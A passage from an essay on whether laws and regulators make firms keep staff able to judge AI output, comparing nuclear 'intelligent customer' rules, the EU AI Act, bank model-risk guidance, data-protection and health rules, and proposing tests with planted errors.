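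Green accepts that better design might help, for instance if people had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's, and does not want algorithms left to run alone. But Green's main proposal is that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and win public approval before it starts. A private insurer does not normally seek public approval for its software, but it can produce the evidence. Before the cut, it can test the reviewers who would remain by planting errors for them to find, and have the executive who wants the cut sign the result. If the reviewers catch 20% of the errors, the insurer should stop counting their review as a safeguard for that task, and either keep more experts or give the AI less to do.

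Planting errors also identifies careless reviewers more reliably than the agreement rate does. Some of the guidance that Green surveyed treats reviewers who agree with the software too often as rubber stamps. But if the software is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, and one who approves everything without reading it will agree 100% of the time, so their records will look almost the same. If somebody plants 50 errors, the perfect reviewer will find all of them and the other will find none.

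## What laws and regulators require of firms

Few laws stop a firm from dismissing everyone who understands a task it has given to AI. The rules that come closest usually require somebody to oversee the AI, but only some require that person to be able to judge its work. A firm that breaches a statute or licence condition can be fined or prosecuted, but firms can sometimes ignore guidance, which describes what a regulator expects, without penalty.

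### The nuclear industry's "intelligent customer"

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has the clearest existing rules requiring firms to keep people who can judge other people's work, though it did not design these rules for AI. Anyone who operates a nuclear site needs a licence, and its binding Condition 36 requires the operator to have enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any change in its organisation or resources that could affect safety.

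ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) is guidance for inspectors on how to assess these capabilities. The term "intelligent customer" has no definition in statute or case law, according to LexisNexis' *Intelligent Customer meaning*. An intelligent customer knows enough to recognise when it needs outside work, specify that work, set the standard for it, supervise it and decide whether to accept the result.

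When an operator hires a contractor to calculate how a reactor would behave in an accident, ONR accepts that the operator's own staff may be unable to do the calculation. But they must know enough to tell whether the contractor used a suitable method and the right data, to see the limits of the result and to challenge it. They should also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, when inspectors ask about it.

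ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure way to keep this knowledge. It also accepts staff on loan from a parent company, and contractors who train and work under the operator's own arrangements. At a new power station, it treats the reactor's designer as an outside resource rather than in-house expertise, even though the designer may know the plant better than anyone. The operator must also identify posts that depend on one person and plan for that person's absence.

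The operator's board should examine any proposal to significantly shrink this core group. An operator considering contracting out major parts of its technical work should assess the effect on safety, justify the plan and share it with ONR. Cost can influence the decision but should not override safety.

ONR's guide does not discuss AI, but it defines a contractor as any outside organisation or person that supplies a product or service under a commercial contract, which seems to include an AI vendor. If the same test applied to insurance, an insurer would fail if it had to forward an inspector's questions to its vendor. The inspector might ask how the claims office decided what the software should do, why it chose this vendor, how it knows that the settlements are good enough, and what it would do if the contract ended.

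The guide links poor decisions about contractors to the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, and to problems building reactors in France and Finland. These cases show why a customer needs to understand what it buys, but not how many accidents the requirement has prevented.

### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act is binding law throughout the European Union. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them at work. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened one of the Act's three main provisions on people's competence and postponed the other two.

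The weakened provision is Article 4, on AI literacy, which broadly means understanding what AI can do, how to use it and what harm it can cause. From February 2025 firms had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not "guarantee any specific level" of it. The duty is already in force and covers providers and deployers of any AI system. An insurer could probably comply by offering its staff a decent course. The course might teach claims handlers that software can give wrong answers that sound certain, but it would not teach them to recognise a suspicious invoice.

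Article 14 mainly binds providers of high-risk AI systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. This duty gives a competent reviewer useful tools but does not require the deployer to employ one. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* explains that, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

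Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the intelligent customer requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a firm that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. On a plain reading, a firm with nobody competent to oversee the system breaks the law. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for most breaches of this kind at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

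The article does not define competence, so a firm could argue that an overseer who understands the software is competent even if she could not do the underlying work. The overseer need not be an employee, and the firm is free to organise its own resources. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

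Some duties in Article 26 also depend on what the firm has noticed. The firm must suspend a system and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, and it must report serious incidents it has identified. A firm that has dismissed its experts will identify fewer incidents and therefore report fewer.

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

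If a firm puts a high-risk system into use before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A recruitment agency that installs its software in November 2027 might therefore never come under Article 26, although ordinary updates could eventually add up to a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

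Much insurance work may fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention claims. Software that recommends refusing to cover an urgent operation could therefore fall outside Article 26, unless it counts as a medical device or the insurer is deciding on behalf of a public authority.

### Bank supervisors' guidance on models

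Banks have used statistical models for decades to approve loans and measure risk, and supervisors have long worried about banks that rely on models they don't understand. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued the current American guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in 2026. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to be objective and the influence to get the model changed.

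That describes a good reviewer well, but the guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on both.

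The guidance's 2011 predecessor, as quoted by the financial analytics company RiskSpan, advised banks to have "as much knowledge in-house as possible" in case a vendor went out of business or either side ended the contract. The 2026 text does not include this advice. It advises banks to understand the models they buy but allows outsiders to validate them.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) has applied since May 2024. It covers banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, but not insurers. Under its principles, the board should make a senior manager accountable for managing the risk from models, and the people who validate a model should have had no part in developing it and no stake in its approval. The principles apply to vendors' models as well as the bank's own, and to AI used in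 modelling. The regulator's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) extended them to the models banks use in stress tests.

A bank that lost its last capable validator would fall short of these expectations, but the regulator might not know. Each bank assesses itself at least once a year, reports the result to its board and shows it to the regulator only on request.

This gap matters more when firms depend on vendors. Wraight (2026) reports that third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, based on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply existing rules. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the examples give little indication of what the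 regulator expects.

### Data protection and health rules

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), binding in the EU since 2018, requires anyone who handles personal data to protect it to a level that suits the risk, taking account of the cost. This includes regularly testing whether the protections work. The article does not prescribe particular staff or qualifications. Britain has kept a similar rule.

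The insurer breaches Article 32 if it dismisses the only administrator who knows which employees should see medical reports and nobody can then set the permissions properly or test them. It could avoid this by hiring an outside specialist for both tasks. Firms must generally report a data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Like the AI Act's duty to report incidents, this duty does not apply until the firm notices the theft.

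Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. A patient might be able to use it if their insurer relied on software alone to refuse to cover an operation, but the article does not specify what the person who intervenes must know.

In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 comes closer to requiring an expert. This mandatory standard requires organisations that provide publicly funded care and introduce health software to have a clinical safety officer, a clinician with current professional registration and training in managing clinical risk. The officer reviews what could go wrong before the software goes live, and again when it changes significantly. A companion standard requires the manufacturer to have a clinical safety officer too.

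A hospital therefore cannot lawfully replace its clinical safety officer with an untrained administrator. The officer judges whether a system is safe to use but does not read everything it produces. An officer who had approved an AI tool for summarising records would have had no reason to see the summary containing a London patient's false diagnosis of diabetes. The hospital could dismiss every clinician who checked such summaries and still meet the requirement to have a safety officer.

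Some American states regulate who or what may make certain decisions. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues can make that decision. An insurer that dismissed its last such clinician could still approve operations but could not lawfully refuse them as medically unnecessary, so insurers have a strong reason to keep one on staff or hire one under contract.

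California's rule sets no minimum time for each decision, so a qualified physician could approve the software's denials very quickly. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 tries to prevent this by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A regulator would still find it hard to tell a physician who agreed with the software after careful thought from one who had not read the file.

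Since August 2025, Illinois has banned AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative and some supporting work, for which they remain responsible. The ban exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a chatbot like Tessa, which taught a course on body image, might have been legal under it.

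### One dismissal under each rule

Suppose that on 31 January 2027 a firm dismisses the last person who can tell when its AI is wrong, and assigns a manager without the relevant training to approve the output. The legal consequences depend on the firm's line of business.

| The firm | Status of the rule | What it would breach | Who would find out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operator in Britain | Binding licence condition, explained in guidance | Its duty to keep enough capable staff and control the change | ONR, before the dismissal if the operator follows its procedures, or at an inspection |
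| Health insurer in California | Binding law | The ban on unqualified refusals, from the first one the manager approves | A patient who appeals, or a state regulator during an audit |
| NHS hospital in England | Binding standard | The duty to have a clinical safety officer, if that was the person dismissed | The hospital, when its next system needs a safety review |
| Recruitment agency in the EU | Binding law, but not until December 2027 | Nothing under Article 26 yet, and perhaps never if it keeps the same system | A national authority, after a complaint or inspection once the law applies |
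| Large British bank | Guidance | The expectation of independent validation | Its board, within a year, and the regulator if it asks |
| Large American bank | Guidance that excludes generative AI | Nothing enforceable | Bank examiners, if unsafe practices result |
| Any firm with personal data in the EU | Binding law | Article 32, if it can no longer keep the data secure | A data protection authority, usually after a breach or complaint |

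Only the nuclear operator is expected to justify the loss of expertise to a regulator in advance. The Californian insurer faces a clear legal limit, but somebody has to discover the breach, and perhaps few patients will appeal. In most of the other cases, an investigation would begin only after something had gone wrong.

Breaches could take a long time to discover even after the AI Act's duties take effect. Suppose the recruitment agency installs a new system in January 2028 and dismisses its last competent reviewer in March, in clear breach of Article 26. In April, the system wrongly rejects a job applicant. She can complain to the authorities and may be entitled to an explanation of the decision, but that explanation would not necessarily reveal that nobody at the agency was competent to check the decision. If an investigator arrives in December, the April records may be gone, because the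 Act generally requires the agency to keep them for only six months.

### Whether firms should face stricter duties

The strongest objection to a general duty to keep experts is its cost to small firms. A qualified reviewer paid $100,000 a year would add $1 per claim at an insurer that handles 100,000 claims in that time, but $10 at one that handles 10,000. The European Union gave a similar reason for weakening Article 4, concluding that strict literacy obligations did not suit every firm and added to the burden, particularly on smaller ones.

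Stricter duties could also delay useful software. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that, in discussions organised by the Bank of England, firms' cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were seen as slowing AI adoption. Delay can cause deaths in medicine, where AI support helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers. A legally required reviewer might even make results worse if the software is usually right and she often overrules it.

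Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that holding managers responsible for overall results matters more than having a person check each decision. Under this approach, a firm could replace human reviewers with better software, but a senior manager would still answer for the outcome.

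A regulator can hold a manager to account only for errors that somebody finds, and fewer are found once the experts have gone. Regulators therefore need independent evidence of how many errors go undetected. A regulator could ask for the share of deliberately planted errors that the firm's reviewers catch, whether those reviewers are people or software. It would need some experts of its own to judge whether the planted errors were hard enough to find, because a firm could pass the test by planting easy ones.

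The reviewer is a real cost for small firms, but they could pay less than $10 a claim by sharing her. If five small insurers did so, each would pay $20,000, or $2 a claim, provided she had time for all their work. The nuclear rules already allow contractors to fill such roles and let operators do less checking where the risk is lower. But ONR expects small operators that depend heavily on suppliers to be strong intelligent customers, because they need to understand what they are buying. A small insurer that leaves nearly all its decisions to a vendor's software is in a similar position.

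The full nuclear system would be hard to extend to thousands of insurers, hospitals and recruitment agencies. ONR oversees only a few dozen sites, and few office errors could do as much harm as a reactor accident. Regulators could more easily copy just the advance scrutiny of staff cuts, and only for critical tasks. For example, a health insurer would have to tell its regulator before it dismissed the last person who could judge whether a refusal was right, and say who would do this afterwards.

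New York asks employers on its layoff notice form whether automation was a cause, which is hard to establish. A regulator could instead ask employers to name someone who can now judge the work. This would avoid the argument about causes, and the regulator could test the person named.
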